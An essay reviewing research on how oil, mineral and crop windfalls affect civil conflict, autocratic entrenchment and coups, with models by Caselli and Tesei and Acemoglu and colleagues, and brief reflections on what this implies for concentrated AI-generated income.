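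Artisanal minerals, such as gold and diamonds that people dig or pan for by hand, don't fit the opportunity-cost argument. Mining them employs many people, so a higher price should reduce conflict, yet conflict increased. Blair and colleagues suggest this is because the goods are so easy to steal. A handful of diamonds is worth a lot and fits in a pocket, and a diamond field along a river is too large to fence. So it may not be enough for income to reach workers if armed men can then take it from them.

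Commercial mines employ fewer people for the amount they produce, so by the same argument a higher price should increase conflict. The studies show no effect, although four estimates are too few to be confident of this. Rebels who capture an industrial copper mine would need to hire engineers and ship tons of ore to make money. Oil also takes a lot of equipment to produce, but rebels can steal it from a pipeline with just a drill and a tanker truck.

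Even a change in the price of a single crop can reduce one kind of violence and increase another. In *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, McGuirk and Burke (2017) studied what happened in food-producing areas when world food prices rose. Fighting over the control of territory decreased but fighting over the harvest increased, a difference that a total count of violent events would hide. When prices are high, a farmer earns more and has less reason to join a rebel army, but his harvest is also worth more to raiders.

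### The state as a prize

Most of the thefts described so far leave the government in place, so a different test is needed of whether people fight for control of the state. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) tests this idea with data on 118 low- and middle-income countries and 65 commodities between 1957 and 2007. If higher export prices make the government more worth capturing, more wars should begin in countries whose exports have become more valuable.

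Bazzi and Blattman found no effect of commodity price changes on new conflicts, even for large changes in countries already at high risk. Rising prices were weakly associated with shorter and less deadly wars. Rebels fighting for the treasury would presumably fight harder as it filled, so both results count against the prize theory, as Bazzi and Blattman say. They think governments spent some of the extra revenue on defeating rebels, and that existing fighters had less reason to continue.

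In an earlier version of their paper, from 2011, Bazzi and Blattman also examined coups. They found little support for either the prize theory or the opportunity-cost theory, and said the evidence went especially against the prize theory. They argued that the field had been distorted by errors and by publication bias, which is journals' tendency to print striking results over dull ones. Blair and colleagues later ran several checks for publication bias among the natural experiments and found no sign of it.

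This is a serious problem for the claim that a larger prize leads to more attempts to take power. Bazzi and Blattman tested the claim directly across many countries over half a century, instead of inferring it from stolen oil. If export windfalls had strongly encouraged people to start civil wars, they should have found that effect.

Still, a government can spend a windfall on defence, so more people may want to take over even if no more of them try. Ongoing wars became slightly shorter and less deadly, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the incentive exists and governments usually offset it, which is less reassuring than if there were no incentive.

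### Reanalysing the cross-country data

The result also depends partly on how researchers measure price shocks. Most countries export several commodities, so researchers combine their prices into an index, weighting each commodity by its share of exports. Bazzi and Blattman updated these shares over time. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, argues that this mixes world prices with local events. For example, if growing unrest stops coffee farmers from exporting, coffee's share falls and the index changes even though no world price has moved. Using shares from before the war doesn't fully solve the problem, because unrest often disrupts the economy well before a war begins.

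Ciccone used the same data but held each country's export shares fixed. He counted a civil war as starting only when a conflict caused at least 1,000 battle deaths in a calendar year. With fixed shares, a one-standard-deviation increase in the agricultural price shock reduced the chance of a civil war starting by about 30%. With shares that changed over time, the effect was less than half as large in most cases and could have been due to chance. A simpler index based only on each country's main farm export gave results between the two.

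The evidence is not overwhelming. The estimated effects are larger in sub-Saharan Africa since 1980, but several of them are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, Ciccone has a good reason to prefer fixed shares, because the aim is to isolate changes that the country did not cause. His reanalysis makes the opportunity-cost effect more credible for full-scale civil wars and removes an apparent conflict with the local studies.

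It does not do the same for the prize theory, because price shocks for minerals, metals, oil and gas still mostly had no significant effect on whether civil wars began. Ciccone notes that he had to combine these commodities into one index, which could hide an effect of oil if other minerals have none.

He also cites Andersen and colleagues (2022), who considered oil separately in 132 countries between 1962 and 2009. They found that higher oil prices made conflict worse in countries with a lot of oil on land and reduced it in countries with a lot of oil at sea. If rebels mainly wanted to control the government, offshore oil should tempt them too, because it also fills the treasury. But rebels can't easily tap an offshore platform or extort money from its crew, so they get nothing from offshore oil while the government can spend the revenue on defence. The link between oil and civil war therefore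 seems to depend a good deal on whether rebels can reach the oil without first winning the war.

### Oil towns and oil countries

Oil made Colombia's oil towns more violent, while export prices had no effect on the outbreak of wars between 1957 and 2007. Both findings can be true because a comparison between towns can miss anything that affects the whole country. Suppose that an oil town and a town without oil each suffer ten attacks a year. The oil price rises, the government buys helicopters with the revenue, and attacks fall to eight in the town without oil but stay at ten in the oil town. Comparing the two would suggest that oil increased violence by two attacks a year, although neither town became more violent. Fighters might also move from one town to the other, so that attacks rise in one and fall in the other without changing the national total. For this reason, Dube and Vargas describe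 their results as differences between municipalities.

The two kinds of study also tend to measure different things. Bazzi and Blattman's strongest claim is about the start of new wars, while the Colombian data cover attacks in a war already under way. It takes much less to get an existing militia to raid a richer town than to get people to form a militia. And a national index that includes both coffee and oil can show no effect when the two have real effects in opposite directions.

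Blair and colleagues found no apparent difference between the results of studies of whole countries and studies of smaller areas. They also found no significant difference between studies of whether conflicts start, whether they continue and how intense they are. So neither distinction explains much of the disagreement across the field as a whole, and the type of commodity seems to matter more. These comparisons are less informative about the state as a prize. Blair and colleagues had planned to compare wars for control of the central government with wars over territory, but too few studies separated the two.

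### From rebels to insiders

The people most likely to seize a modern state are already inside it, and civil war is an imperfect guide to what they would do. One difference is that a general planning a coup needs far fewer people than an armed group fighting a civil war. In Colombia, the main paramilitary coalition had more than 15,000 fighters in the late 1990s, and in the 2000s the FARC had an estimated 16,000 to 20,000 and the ELN had 4,000 to 6,000. Farm wages matter when a group has to recruit that many people. Better civilian jobs might make a general's soldiers somewhat less willing to follow him, but they would not change much for him personally.

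Whether workers or owners earn the country's new income also matters to someone like the general, but for a different reason. If the money goes in small amounts to thousands of farmers, he has less to take unless the government can tax them heavily. If it goes to the treasury as royalties, he gets control of it by becoming president. So a boom that mainly benefits workers may discourage rebels by giving them better-paid work. It may also discourage plotters, though more weakly, because it adds little to what they would gain by taking power.

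Insiders can also take assets that rebels can't. A rebel commander has little use for an industrial mine or an offshore oil platform, but a new president inherits its engineers, export licences and tax payments without having to understand how it works. The absence of any visible effect from commercial mines, and the calming effect of offshore oil, are therefore evidence about people who must fight to capture an asset, and provide little evidence about people who could take it by signing a decree. AI income may therefore be vulnerable to insiders even if data centres are hard to loot.

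Unlike a coup plotter, who usually has to take the whole presidency or nothing, rebels can steal from a pipeline for years without attacking the capital. A higher oil price may therefore increase theft without increasing attempts to take power. This makes the evidence on rapacity hard to apply to coups, and Blair and colleagues found too few studies to analyse coups separately.

Most of the natural experiments look for effects at about the time the price changes, so they are good at detecting raids but bad at detecting slow executive aggrandizement. They can also miss changes that involve little open fighting. Dube and Vargas describe a case in which the mayors of six Colombian oil municipalities gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their towns' budgets. A dataset of attacks and casualties would not record that agreement.

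## What windfalls lead rulers to do

When the price of oil rises, the people who already control the revenue usually benefit first. They may try to keep it by banning a political party or bribing an editor, without a coup or battle.

### How a ruler divides the money

In *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) model a ruler who receives the same income from natural resources each year. This income, A, could be oil royalties, the profits of a state mining company, or what a government marketing board earns by exporting farmers' coffee. The ruler divides it between consumption and *self-preservation*, B. Consumption covers anything he enjoys, from a Swiss bank account to a new hospital that makes him proud. Self-preservation covers anything that improves his chances of keeping power. Rulers tend to start with patronage and bought votes, go on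 to intimidation and irregular elections, and in the worst cases ban parties and make opponents disappear.

A potential challenger then decides whether to try to replace him. In a democracy this might be the strongest opposition candidate, and in an autocracy it might be a general. If he stays out, he keeps his outside option. If he tries, he wins with probability p, which falls as the ruler spends more. In slightly simpler notation than the original,

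p = q × e^(−kB)

Here q is the challenger's chance of winning if the ruler spends nothing, and k is how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar cuts the challenger's remaining chance by the same percentage, so the early dollars reduce it the most and no amount eliminates it. Caselli and Tesei treat B = 0 as democracy, because the contest is then free and fair, and a larger B as a harsher autocracy.

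The value of holding office is

V = (E + A − B) / (1 − β(1 − p))

E is the pleasure of office apart from the money, and β is what a dollar next year is worth today. The top line is what the ruler enjoys each year. Dividing by the bottom line turns that into a lump sum, allowing for his impatience and for the chance that he loses office. He raises B until the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of extra safety, which happens when kpβV = 1. If even the first dollar buys less than that, he spends nothing and the country is a democracy. This is the case as long as A is no higher than

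A₀ = (1 − β(1 − q)) / (βqk) − E

Suppose that q is one half, k is 0.1, β is 0.8 and E is 5. The threshold A₀ is then 10, and the ruler's choices look like this:

| Resource income (A) | Spending on self-preservation (B) | Challenger's chance (p) | Value of office (V) | Challenger's average gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 17 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 25 | 10 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 28% | 45 | 10 |
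| 30 | 10.6 | 17% | 72 | 10 |
| 40 | 14.2 | 12% | 104 | 10 |

Above the threshold, the first ten units of extra income raise self-preservation spending by 5.9, the next ten by 4.7, and the ten after that by 3.6. A ruler who has already cut his challenger's chance of success to 12% has little to gain by cutting it further. This is why Caselli and Tesei expect a windfall to change less where autocracy is already entrenched.

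The last column may help explain why export windfalls don't seem to start more civil wars. When income rises from 10 to 40, office becomes four times as valuable, but the challenger's average gain from trying stays the same because the ruler's extra spending offsets the increase. The offset is exact because of the formula Caselli and Tesei chose for p, but the example shows how a larger prize could leave the number of attempts unchanged, make fewer of them succeed, and still leave power more concentrated.

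### Motive and money

Resource income gives the ruler a motive to stay in power, because he keeps it only if he survives, and it also pays for his efforts to survive. Caselli and Tesei show that he never wants to spend more on self-preservation than he has, so in their model windfalls affect his choices through the motive. In a 2004 model by Acemoglu, Verdier and Robinson, by contrast, windfalls strengthen a corrupt ruler mainly by giving him more money to spend.

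Windfalls can concentrate power even if the prize claim is false. If a dictator has always wanted to crush the opposition but could not afford enough police, an oil boom would let him do it without making him want power more. A study that compares only prices and political outcomes can't distinguish this from a case in which the boom made him keener to stay in office. News about future income would be a better test, because an oil discovery makes office more valuable years before any oil money arrives, although a government may be able to borrow against that future income.

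The ruler can also spend less to completely deter a challenger who has a better career outside politics. Caselli and Tesei assume that complete deterrence always costs too much to be worthwhile, but they note that without this assumption some resource-rich countries could become stable autocracies where nobody challenges the ruler. So if AI made private life very comfortable, fewer people might try to seize power, but fewer might also try to take it back from someone who had seized it.

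A ruler's choices also depend on what he expects after losing office. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, an earlier draft of the same work, describe a version of the model in which defeated politicians can earn a good living outside politics. Rulers then accept fair contests at much higher levels of resource income than they do where politics is the only way to get rich. Conversely, a ruler may expect the next government to persecute him. He will then try harder to stay in power, and his successor will have the same reason to. The published paper mentions that two countries with the same income might then settle into quite different levels of repression.

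### Export prices and political change in 131 countries

Caselli and Tesei tested the model on 131 countries between 1962 and 2009. For each country they picked the commodity that was most often its top export. It was oil for 30 countries, coffee for 11, and one of 30 other commodities for the rest. They then compared the average yearly change in that commodity's world price over three years with the change in the country's political system in the following year.

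Caselli and Tesei measure the political system with Polity2, a yearly score for each country from −10 (extreme autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). It reflects how people choose their leaders, what limits the leaders face and how freely others can compete with them. Caselli and Tesei count a country as an autocracy if its score was below zero four years earlier. They compare each country with its own usual trend and with other countries in the same year, so they can't mistake a worldwide wave of democratisation for an effect of commodity prices.

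Across all countries, price rises had no statistically significant effect. Among autocracies, price growth ten percentage points a year faster lowered the next year's score by about 0.03 points. Among democracies, it raised the score by about 0.01 points, which could easily be chance. The result for autocracies is also fairly weak on its own, since an effect this large would arise by chance a bit less than one time in ten, but it becomes clearer once Caselli and Tesei account for how autocratic each country was at the start.

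They report that a 10% price rise lowers the score of a weak autocracy at −2 by 1.65 points in the long run, and that of a firmer autocracy at −6 by 0.8 points. At −10 the effect is close to zero. In their examples, a weak autocracy like Ecuador would need a 24% price rise to become as autocratic as Nigeria, and Nigeria would need a 50% rise to become as autocratic as Saudi Arabia.

These long-run figures probably overstate the effect. They roughly equal the one-year effect divided by the rate at which an autocracy's score drifts back to normal, about 6% a year. That amounts to assuming that the price keeps growing ten percentage points faster every year, indefinitely. The same estimates imply that a single 10% rise would lower the weak autocracy's score by only about a tenth of a point, and that even a doubling of the price would lower it by about one point. The effect is in the direction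 the model predicts, but ordinary price movements have a fairly small influence on how autocratic a country becomes.

Some of the result might come from the scale itself, since a country at −10 can't fall any lower. Caselli and Tesei checked for this in several ways and found that the effect was already much weaker for countries at −6 and −7 than for those between −5 and 0, although countries at −7 still have room to fall. When they kept only the 90 countries that never reached either end of the scale, the estimate of how much the effect varies among autocracies was similar in size but no longer statistically significant with their main method.

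The pattern also held when members of the oil exporters' group OPEC and large producers that might influence the world price were left out. With a basket of exports in place of the main export, the pattern was similar but not always statistically significant. The most helpful check for the prize theory includes only the 65 countries where the main export makes up the largest share of the economy. In this group, the estimated effect in an average autocracy is about 40% larger than in the full sample, as one would expect if bigger windfalls give rulers more reason to hold on to power.

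The estimated effect in an average autocracy is about three times as large in countries whose main export is *not* oil, though the margins of error are wide and the true gap could be much smaller. This is hard to explain, because oil money goes to the state more directly than most other export income, so the model should apply best to oil. Still, higher prices for crops and other farm goods seem to help autocrats as well, even though they tend to reduce fighting. Governments can take farmers' income, for example through marketing boards and official exchange rates that differ from market rates. Income that workers earn may therefore calm a rebellion and also add to what the ruler gains from holding power.

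### Kazakhstan in 2002

Kazakhstan is the paper's leading example. President Nursultan Nazarbayev had held office since independence and gradually expanded his powers by decree. Only he could propose constitutional amendments, dissolve parliament or call a referendum. In 2002 he enacted a law that made it much harder for political parties to keep their legal status, and the number of legal parties fell from nineteen to eight by 2003. He also imprisoned two leaders of the main opposition party on corruption charges. Kazakhstan's Polity2 score dropped from −4 to −6 after three years in which the oil price doubled, rising by an average of 27% a year.

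The timing fits, but Nazarbayev was already accumulating power and may have been reacting to the opposition party, regardless of the oil price. Nobody can observe what he would have done in 2002 if oil had stayed cheap. Caselli and Tesei also chose the case to illustrate their result, and autocrats who did nothing during the same boom would have been less interesting examples.

The paper's own estimates suggest attributing little of the drop to oil. For a country at −4, price growth of 27% a year implies a fall of roughly 0.2 points in the following year, a tenth of Kazakhstan's actual drop. This average could mean that, out of ten countries in Kazakhstan's position, one would drop two points because of the oil price and the other nine would not change. The account of what happened in Kazakhstan does not show whether it was that one country.

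El Salvador's main export was coffee. In 1977, after three years in which the coffee price rose by an average of 41% a year, the ruling conservatives won a presidential election through clumsy fraud. Government forces attacked the crowd that gathered to protest, killing as many as fifty people, and the country's score fell from −1 to −6. Caselli and Tesei describe a coffee oligarchy in neighbouring Guatemala that backed the government's repression. In both countries a small elite had a great deal to defend, even though coffee takes thousands of people to pick.

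### Whether oil causes autocracy at all

The study of export prices is part of a longer argument about the *resource curse*, the idea that natural wealth can harm a country's politics or economy. The political scientist Michael Ross is one of its best-known proponents. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2013), he charts the 114 countries that had authoritarian governments in 1960, or at independence if that came later. The more oil income a country had per person, the less of the following period it spent as a democracy. Spain, Portugal and Turkey, which democratised early, had little or no oil, and no country with a high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960.

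Most of the countries with a lot of oil and no democracy are in the Middle East and North Africa, so something else about the region could explain both its politics and its place on the chart. Ross cites Tsui (2011), who tried to rule this out by using oil discoveries around the world to isolate the part of a country's oil wealth that its politics probably didn't cause. Tsui found that more oil led to less democracy. A 2013 statistical review by Ahmadov combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and concluded that oil has a robust negative effect on democracy.

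Haber and Menaldo (2011) dispute that oil causes autocracy. If it did, a country should have become less democratic as its oil income grew. They tested this with data going back to 1800, comparing each country with its own past and controlling for worldwide changes from year to year. With these controls, the link lost statistical significance or even reversed.

In *The big oil change*, a reply to Haber and Menaldo, Andersen and Ross (2014) accept that there may have been no resource curse before the 1970s, but find a pronounced one since about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. Andersen and Ross overturned Haber and Menaldo's result using the same data, by letting the effect of oil differ before and after 1980. They also argue that Haber and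 Menaldo tested the wrong claim, because oil's best-supported effect is to keep existing autocracies in place.

As this last point shows, comparing a country with its own past can miss a cause that prevents change. If oil money has kept a monarchy in power for sixty years, the country's democracy score will have hardly moved, so the comparison will detect little or no effect. This may be partly why the price study by Caselli and Tesei found no effect in entrenched autocracies.

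| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with more and less oil (Ross's chart) | Only that each country began under authoritarian rule | Region, religion, history and anything else that differs between countries |
| The same country as its oil income changes (Haber and Menaldo) | Permanent features of the country and worldwide changes in each year | Politics can change how much oil a country produces, and a country that stays autocratic throughout adds little |
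| The same, with separate effects before and after 1980 (Andersen and Ross) | The same | Other things that changed around 1980 |
| The same country as the world price of its main export changes (Caselli and Tesei) | The same, and the country's influence on its own production | The study can miss effects that take many years |

The second row contains Caselli and Tesei's main objection to Haber and Menaldo, whose measure of oil income depends partly on how much oil a country pumps, which a change of government can affect. For instance, a new dictator might scare off foreign drillers, so that oil income falls just as the country becomes less democratic. This would hide a resource curse. Using world prices avoids this problem.

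Studies based on prices disagree, though. Wacziarg (2012) found no sign that oil windfalls increase autocracy, but he used the same world oil price for every country and so could not separate its effect from other worldwide trends. Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei (2012) found that when the oil price rises, countries that export a lot of oil move towards democracy. Caselli and Tesei suggest that this is their own result in another form, because the biggest oil exporters tend to be entrenched autocracies, which move less towards autocracy in a boom than milder ones do. That may be right, but it takes some explaining to reconcile the two conclusions when they rest on the same type of evidence.

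Andersen and Ross's reply has a good historical basis, because nationalisation let whoever ruled collect the oil profits. But the timing may also reflect the fall of many dictatorships in Latin America and eastern Europe during the 1980s and around 1990, which gave more opportunities to see which countries resisted the trend. Before then, autocracies would usually have stayed autocratic with or without oil. Ross himself says researchers don't agree on why the effect appeared when it did.

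Herb (2005) suggested that oil also makes people richer, which may help democracy enough to cancel oil's direct harm. Alexeev and Conrad (2011) compared the two effects and found that the harm was larger. AI would probably raise incomes too, so a larger prize could bring some of the same benefit.

The evidence that oil has helped autocracies last since about 1980 is stronger than the evidence that oil turns democracies into autocracies. Oil may help autocracies last because it makes power more valuable to rulers, so they try harder to keep it, or because it gives them more money to spend on staying in power, which they already wanted to do.

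### Institutions

Some countries have become rich from natural resources without any of this happening. Many researchers attribute this to institutions, meaning the courts, auditors, civil service rules and other arrangements that limit what powerful people can do with public money. Ross describes two influential models from 2006. In one, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik distinguish "grabber friendly" institutions from "producer friendly" ones. Where institutions favour grabbers, an ambitious person can gain more by using government connections to get oil money than by running a factory. A boom then draws talent away from useful work, and national income can fall. Where institutions favour producers, connections are worth less and the same boom makes the country richer.

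Their model is about national income. Robinson, Torvik and Verdier come closer to modelling the ruler's decision. In their model, resource income makes politicians value office more, so they try to keep it by giving supporters public jobs. If institutions are weak, politicians spend much of the windfall on patronage and a bloated public payroll. This is the self-preservation spending that Caselli and Tesei describe, but it depends on politicians being free to hire whom they like. The windfall is much less useful to them if an independent board appoints civil servants by examination.

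In Caselli and Tesei's model, such a board would reduce k, the effectiveness of self-preservation spending, which would raise the income at which a ruler first becomes autocratic. They also consider a ruler who can win support by spending on schools or roads. He uses only the method that gives him more safety per dollar, and if that method is providing good public services, he stays democratic however large the windfall.

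Institutions can also make power less lucrative by limiting how much of the money a leader can keep. Ross cites a study by Andersen and colleagues (2012) of bank deposits in havens such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands. When oil and gas income rose in autocracies, their citizens' deposits in these havens rose too, and at least 8% of the income seems to have ended up there. Deposits held by citizens of democracies showed no such increase. The data don't show whether the owners were presidents or businesspeople, but the difference suggests that control of oil money is worth more to the people in charge when nobody can check the accounts.

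Who owns the oil industry may also matter. Luong and Weinthal (2010) studied five former Soviet states with oil or gas and concluded that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Where private companies, especially foreign ones, had the main role, governments were likely to have stronger systems for managing taxes and spending. Five countries is a small sample, but the finding fits Andersen and Ross's account, in which oil became a political problem after governments took it over.

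Even strong institutions may not survive a boom, however, because a windfall gives politicians a reason to attack them. In an earlier book on timber booms in Southeast Asia, Ross argued that politicians dismantled the institutions that governed how the forests were used. A forestry department that allocates logging permits by strict rules stops a minister from handing them to his allies, and the higher the price of timber, the more he gains by dismantling the department.

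### Do institutions protect democracies?

The price study found no effect in democracies, but this doesn't prove that their institutions work. Caselli and Tesei sorted countries by their political score at the start, and countries with high scores differ from autocracies in many ways besides their courts. They are often richer, for example, and their defeated politicians have better careers to go to. Researchers can't assign courts to countries at random to find out which difference matters.

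Price rises didn't make democracies more autocratic even when Caselli and Tesei kept only countries that depend heavily on their main export. So the main reason for this result is probably not that windfalls were too small to matter in democracies, many of which have diversified economies.

The estimates are imprecise, however. With the usual 95% margin of error, the true effect in democracies could be anything from a fall about three quarters as large as the one estimated for autocracies to a sizeable rise. Caselli and Tesei therefore found no sign of harm in democracies, but they did not show that democracies are immune.

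The data may also have a selection problem. Democracies that a resource boom could easily destroy may have collapsed before the data begin, leaving unusually sturdy ones. Ross notes that oil-rich democracies are rare outside wealthy countries, so it is hard to know how stable they are there. Some studies find that oil makes democracies last longer, while others find that it can help bring them down in sub-Saharan Africa or, more generally, in low- and middle-income countries. If the latter are right, a country's wealth or the quality of its institutions is a better guide to its resistance to windfalls than whether it is a democracy.

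A national score can also miss smaller abuses. Ross describes five studies of local politics in the United States, Brazil and Argentina, all of which found that windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer. In Brazil, a 10% increase in federal transfers was associated with less educated candidates for mayor and a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that random audits uncovered. Another Brazilian study found that oil money gave mayors a strong advantage in seeking re-election, but only in the short run. Local officials in democracies therefore seem to benefit from windfalls, but national democracy may survive because a mayor has few ways to change the rules of the next election, or because voters eventually notice what he does with the money.

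The model explains the lack of effect differently, without relying on courts or auditors. A country whose resource income is below the threshold stays democratic after a small increase because its ruler still has too little to defend. In the example with a threshold of 10, a country with an income of 4 doesn't change if its income rises by 10%, to 4.4. If its income rises to 40, the ruler spends more than a third of it on staying in power. Caselli and Tesei warn that a large windfall could turn a democracy into an autocracy, but their data can't test this because they cover ordinary price changes.

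That limit matters when applying their results to AI. An oil price shock might raise a country's export income by half for a few years, while people who worry about AI have in mind a new source of income that could exceed all existing tax revenue. The fact that democracies coped with oil shocks for fifty years therefore provides limited reassurance about AI. Strong institutions would raise the threshold, but AI could also lower it. If better surveillance and automated policing doubled the effectiveness of self-preservation spending, the threshold in the example would fall from 10 to 2.5. The country with an income of 4 would then be above the threshold, and its ruler would start spending about a quarter of that income on staying in power, even without a windfall.

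## What oil prices and oil discoveries do to coups

Coups are the closest historical match for the claim that a larger prize leads to more attempts to seize power, because the plotters are insiders who need few helpers and immediately control the treasury if they succeed.

Even so, many plotters may want something narrower than the national income. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) cites the political scientist Eric Nordlinger, who believed that most coups are at least partly about protecting the army's own interests. An officer who stages a coup because the president has cut the defence budget might do the same in a country without oil.

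### Oil on land and oil at sea

Nordvik (2019), in *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?*, notes that no earlier empirical study had found a link between oil and coups. He separated onshore from offshore oil production and found that oil price shocks promoted coups in countries whose oil is mostly onshore and prevented them in countries whose oil is mostly offshore. An earlier version, Nordvik (2014), covers 172 countries from 1900 to 2012 and reports the same difference.

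The two effects can cancel out in a study that pools all oil producers, which could explain why other researchers found no effect. Bazzi and Blattman's early null result on coups has this weakness because their study doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of oil.

The difference between onshore and offshore oil is hard to explain with the simplest version of the prize claim, since both bring in government revenue. Nordvik's explanation is that onshore oil, unlike offshore oil, leads governments to build up their armies, which can remove a leader as well as protect him.

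In *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation*, the 132-country study that Ciccone cites, Tesei, Andersen and Nordvik attribute the similar contrast in civil conflict to rebels' ability to loot onshore but not offshore oil. Looting could affect coups too, for example if officers turn against a president who is losing a war to well-funded rebels. But officers don't need to loot oil to stage a coup, so the explanation fits coups less well than rebellions.

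The two accounts also seem to disagree about the effect of more valuable offshore oil. Nordvik thinks it is safe for the leader because the leader doesn't build up the army, while in the paper on civil conflict the government becomes better at fighting. Both could be right if governments with offshore oil buy helicopters and pay a small presidential guard very well instead of recruiting more battalions. A good test would need data on what kind of forces the money paid for, not just total military spending.

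Another possible explanation is that offshore producers differ from onshore producers in other ways. The drop in coups when oil prices rise must come from offshore producers where a coup was a real danger, since a price rise can't prevent coups in a country like Norway that never has any. Those countries may differ from onshore producers in, for example, how much of the oil money reaches the president directly. If he collects it all from a few foreign companies, he can easily pay off his generals. This would explain why offshore oil protects him, but not why onshore oil endangers him. The main strength of Nordvik's explanation is that it accounts for both.

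### The guard's dilemma

The risk that a leader's protectors may overthrow him is sometimes called the guard's dilemma. Acemoglu and colleagues model it with a rich elite, a larger group of poorer citizens, and an army. The elite runs the country and fears democracy because voters would tax the rich to pay for public services. It can prevent democracy only by creating an army strong enough to repress the citizens, but such an army is also strong enough to take over.

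The elite therefore has three options. It can do without repression and allow democracy. It can build a strong army and pay the soldiers an *efficiency wage*, which is more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose by rebelling. Or it can build the army, pay it less, and accept the risk of a coup. A strong army is most attractive when inequality is high, because the elite would then lose a lot under democracy, and when the army is good at repression. Accepting the risk is sometimes the elite's best option, so in this model a coup can happen even if no one has made a mistake.

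The coup condition gives a rough estimate of how much a ruler must pay his generals to keep them loyal. Suppose control is worth 100, and the generals have a 30% chance of taking it and would lose 10 if they failed. An attempt is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 23 to them, so the ruler has to pay them at least 23. If the value of control doubles, the minimum payment rises to 53. If the ruler also responds by building a bigger army, and this raises the generals' chance to 50%, the minimum payment rises to 95, nearly half the value of control.

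Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their argument with Central America. In Guatemala and El Salvador, elites created armies to repress the poor, and by the 1950s these armies had become strong enough to set up their own dictatorships. Costa Rica disbanded its army in 1949 and has remained a democracy since. The contrast can't show that the armies caused the difference, since a country whose leaders feel able to abolish its army may already be more peaceful than its neighbours.

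New democracies are especially vulnerable to coups in the model. A democracy that inherits a large army will want to shrink it as soon as it can, and the soldiers know this. The government can pay them well today but can't convincingly promise to keep doing so, and today's pay may be less than they would gain by ruling. A foreign threat lowers the risk of a coup, because soldiers have more reason to believe that a country that needs its army will keep paying for it.

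Natural resources increase what soldiers could capture, so the model predicts that they make democracies more likely to fall to a coup. Under an elite dictatorship, resources in the model could raise or lower the risk of a coup, because the army is more tempted to seize power, but the elite has more reason to repress and more money to buy the army off.

Little direct evidence supports the prediction about democracies. Caselli and Tesei found no sign that higher export prices make democracies more autocratic, but they measured changes in political systems, not attempted coups. The model also applies mostly to new democracies that have inherited a powerful army, so a long-established democracy with a small army should be much safer.

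The evidence on whether oil leads to larger armies is slightly better. *Resource Discoveries and Duration of Autocratic Leadership* (Brausmann and Grieg, 2019) reports that a 2013 study of oil and conflict by Cotet and Tsui found that oil discoveries tend to increase military spending in non-democracies. This supports the first half of the dilemma, that a ruler with more to protect spends more on guards.

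*Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (Brausmann and Grieg, 2023), a later version of the same work, offers tentative evidence for the second half. In most of its comparisons, military spending has no clear relationship with a dictator's risk of being overthrown. In the one that also accounts for oil exploration, an extra billion dollars of military spending is associated with a risk about 7% higher. That link disappears when Brausmann and Grieg exclude military coups, and spending then seems to protect the ruler against everyone else. We would expect this pattern if soldiers protect a ruler from other people but threaten him themselves. However, a ruler may spend more on the army because he already expects a coup, and secretive governments publish poor figures.

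The dilemma depends on the guards being people who could want power for themselves. If AI systems replaced them, a ruler might be able to defend a much larger prize without creating a rival. He would still have to trust whoever can give the systems orders or change how they work, but that could be a few engineers instead of an officer corps.

### When the money has yet to arrive

An oil discovery partly separates the motive to hold power from the money to defend it, because production usually begins six to eight years later, according to research that Brausmann and Grieg cite. Researchers usually study *giant* fields, which hold at least 500 million barrels of oil or the equivalent in gas. A government can decide to look for a giant field, but it can't choose the year of the discovery.

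The separation is only partial because governments can borrow. Foreign money tends to flow into a country soon after a big discovery because lenders expect oil revenue to cover the loans. The president can start spending it right away, whereas a plotter will struggle to get a loan that he can repay only if his coup succeeds. But Ross has described rebel groups that raised money by selling claims on resources they hoped to capture.

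Studies disagree about how oil discoveries affect armed conflict. In *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?*, Lei and Michaels (2011) studied giant discoveries worldwide since 1946. They found that a discovery increases oil production and exports per person by up to 50% on average, and raises the chance of internal armed conflict by about five to eight percentage points. This is a large increase, since Brausmann and Grieg (2019 draft) put the normal chance at about 10%. The increase was especially large in countries that had experienced armed conflict or a coup in the previous ten years.

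Cotet and Tsui also used oil discoveries and found no link between them and internal armed conflict. They suggested that oil wealth may help governments deter or defeat rebels. Brausmann and Grieg attribute the disagreement to differences in data and method, especially that Lei and Michaels allowed for a delay between a discovery and any conflict.

The extra conflict in the Lei and Michaels result came roughly four to eight years after the discovery, about when production usually starts, which makes the result less useful as evidence about the effect of expected income. People may have been fighting over money that had begun to arrive, or over land and jobs around the new wells. If news of the discovery alone had made the state worth fighting for, at least some of the violence would probably have come sooner.

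Bell and Wolford (2015) argue in *Oil Discoveries, Shifting Power, and Civil Conflict* that oil discoveries lead to civil conflict only in poorer states, where future oil revenue would make the government much stronger than its opponents. This is Powell's commitment problem, with the rebels as the side about to grow weaker. It would also explain why researchers who average across rich and poor countries could find little effect.

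### Do discoveries help dictators survive?

Brausmann and Grieg studied the effect of discoveries on dictators directly. They begin with a model in which a ruler controls the oil but gives the opposition a fixed share of the income. The opposition can keep collecting its share and put up with repression, or it can stage a coup at a time of its choosing. If it attacks after T years and succeeds with probability p, they define the ruler's average time in power as

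T / p

If attacks come every ten years and half of them succeed, the average time in power is 20 years. An oil discovery can lengthen that time by delaying attacks or making them less likely to succeed.

In the model, an oil discovery makes power more valuable, but it also makes waiting more profitable, because the opposition's share of the income grows. That share shrinks as the oil runs out, and the opposition attacks when its share no longer makes up for the repression. A bigger oil field takes longer to run down, so the coup comes later.

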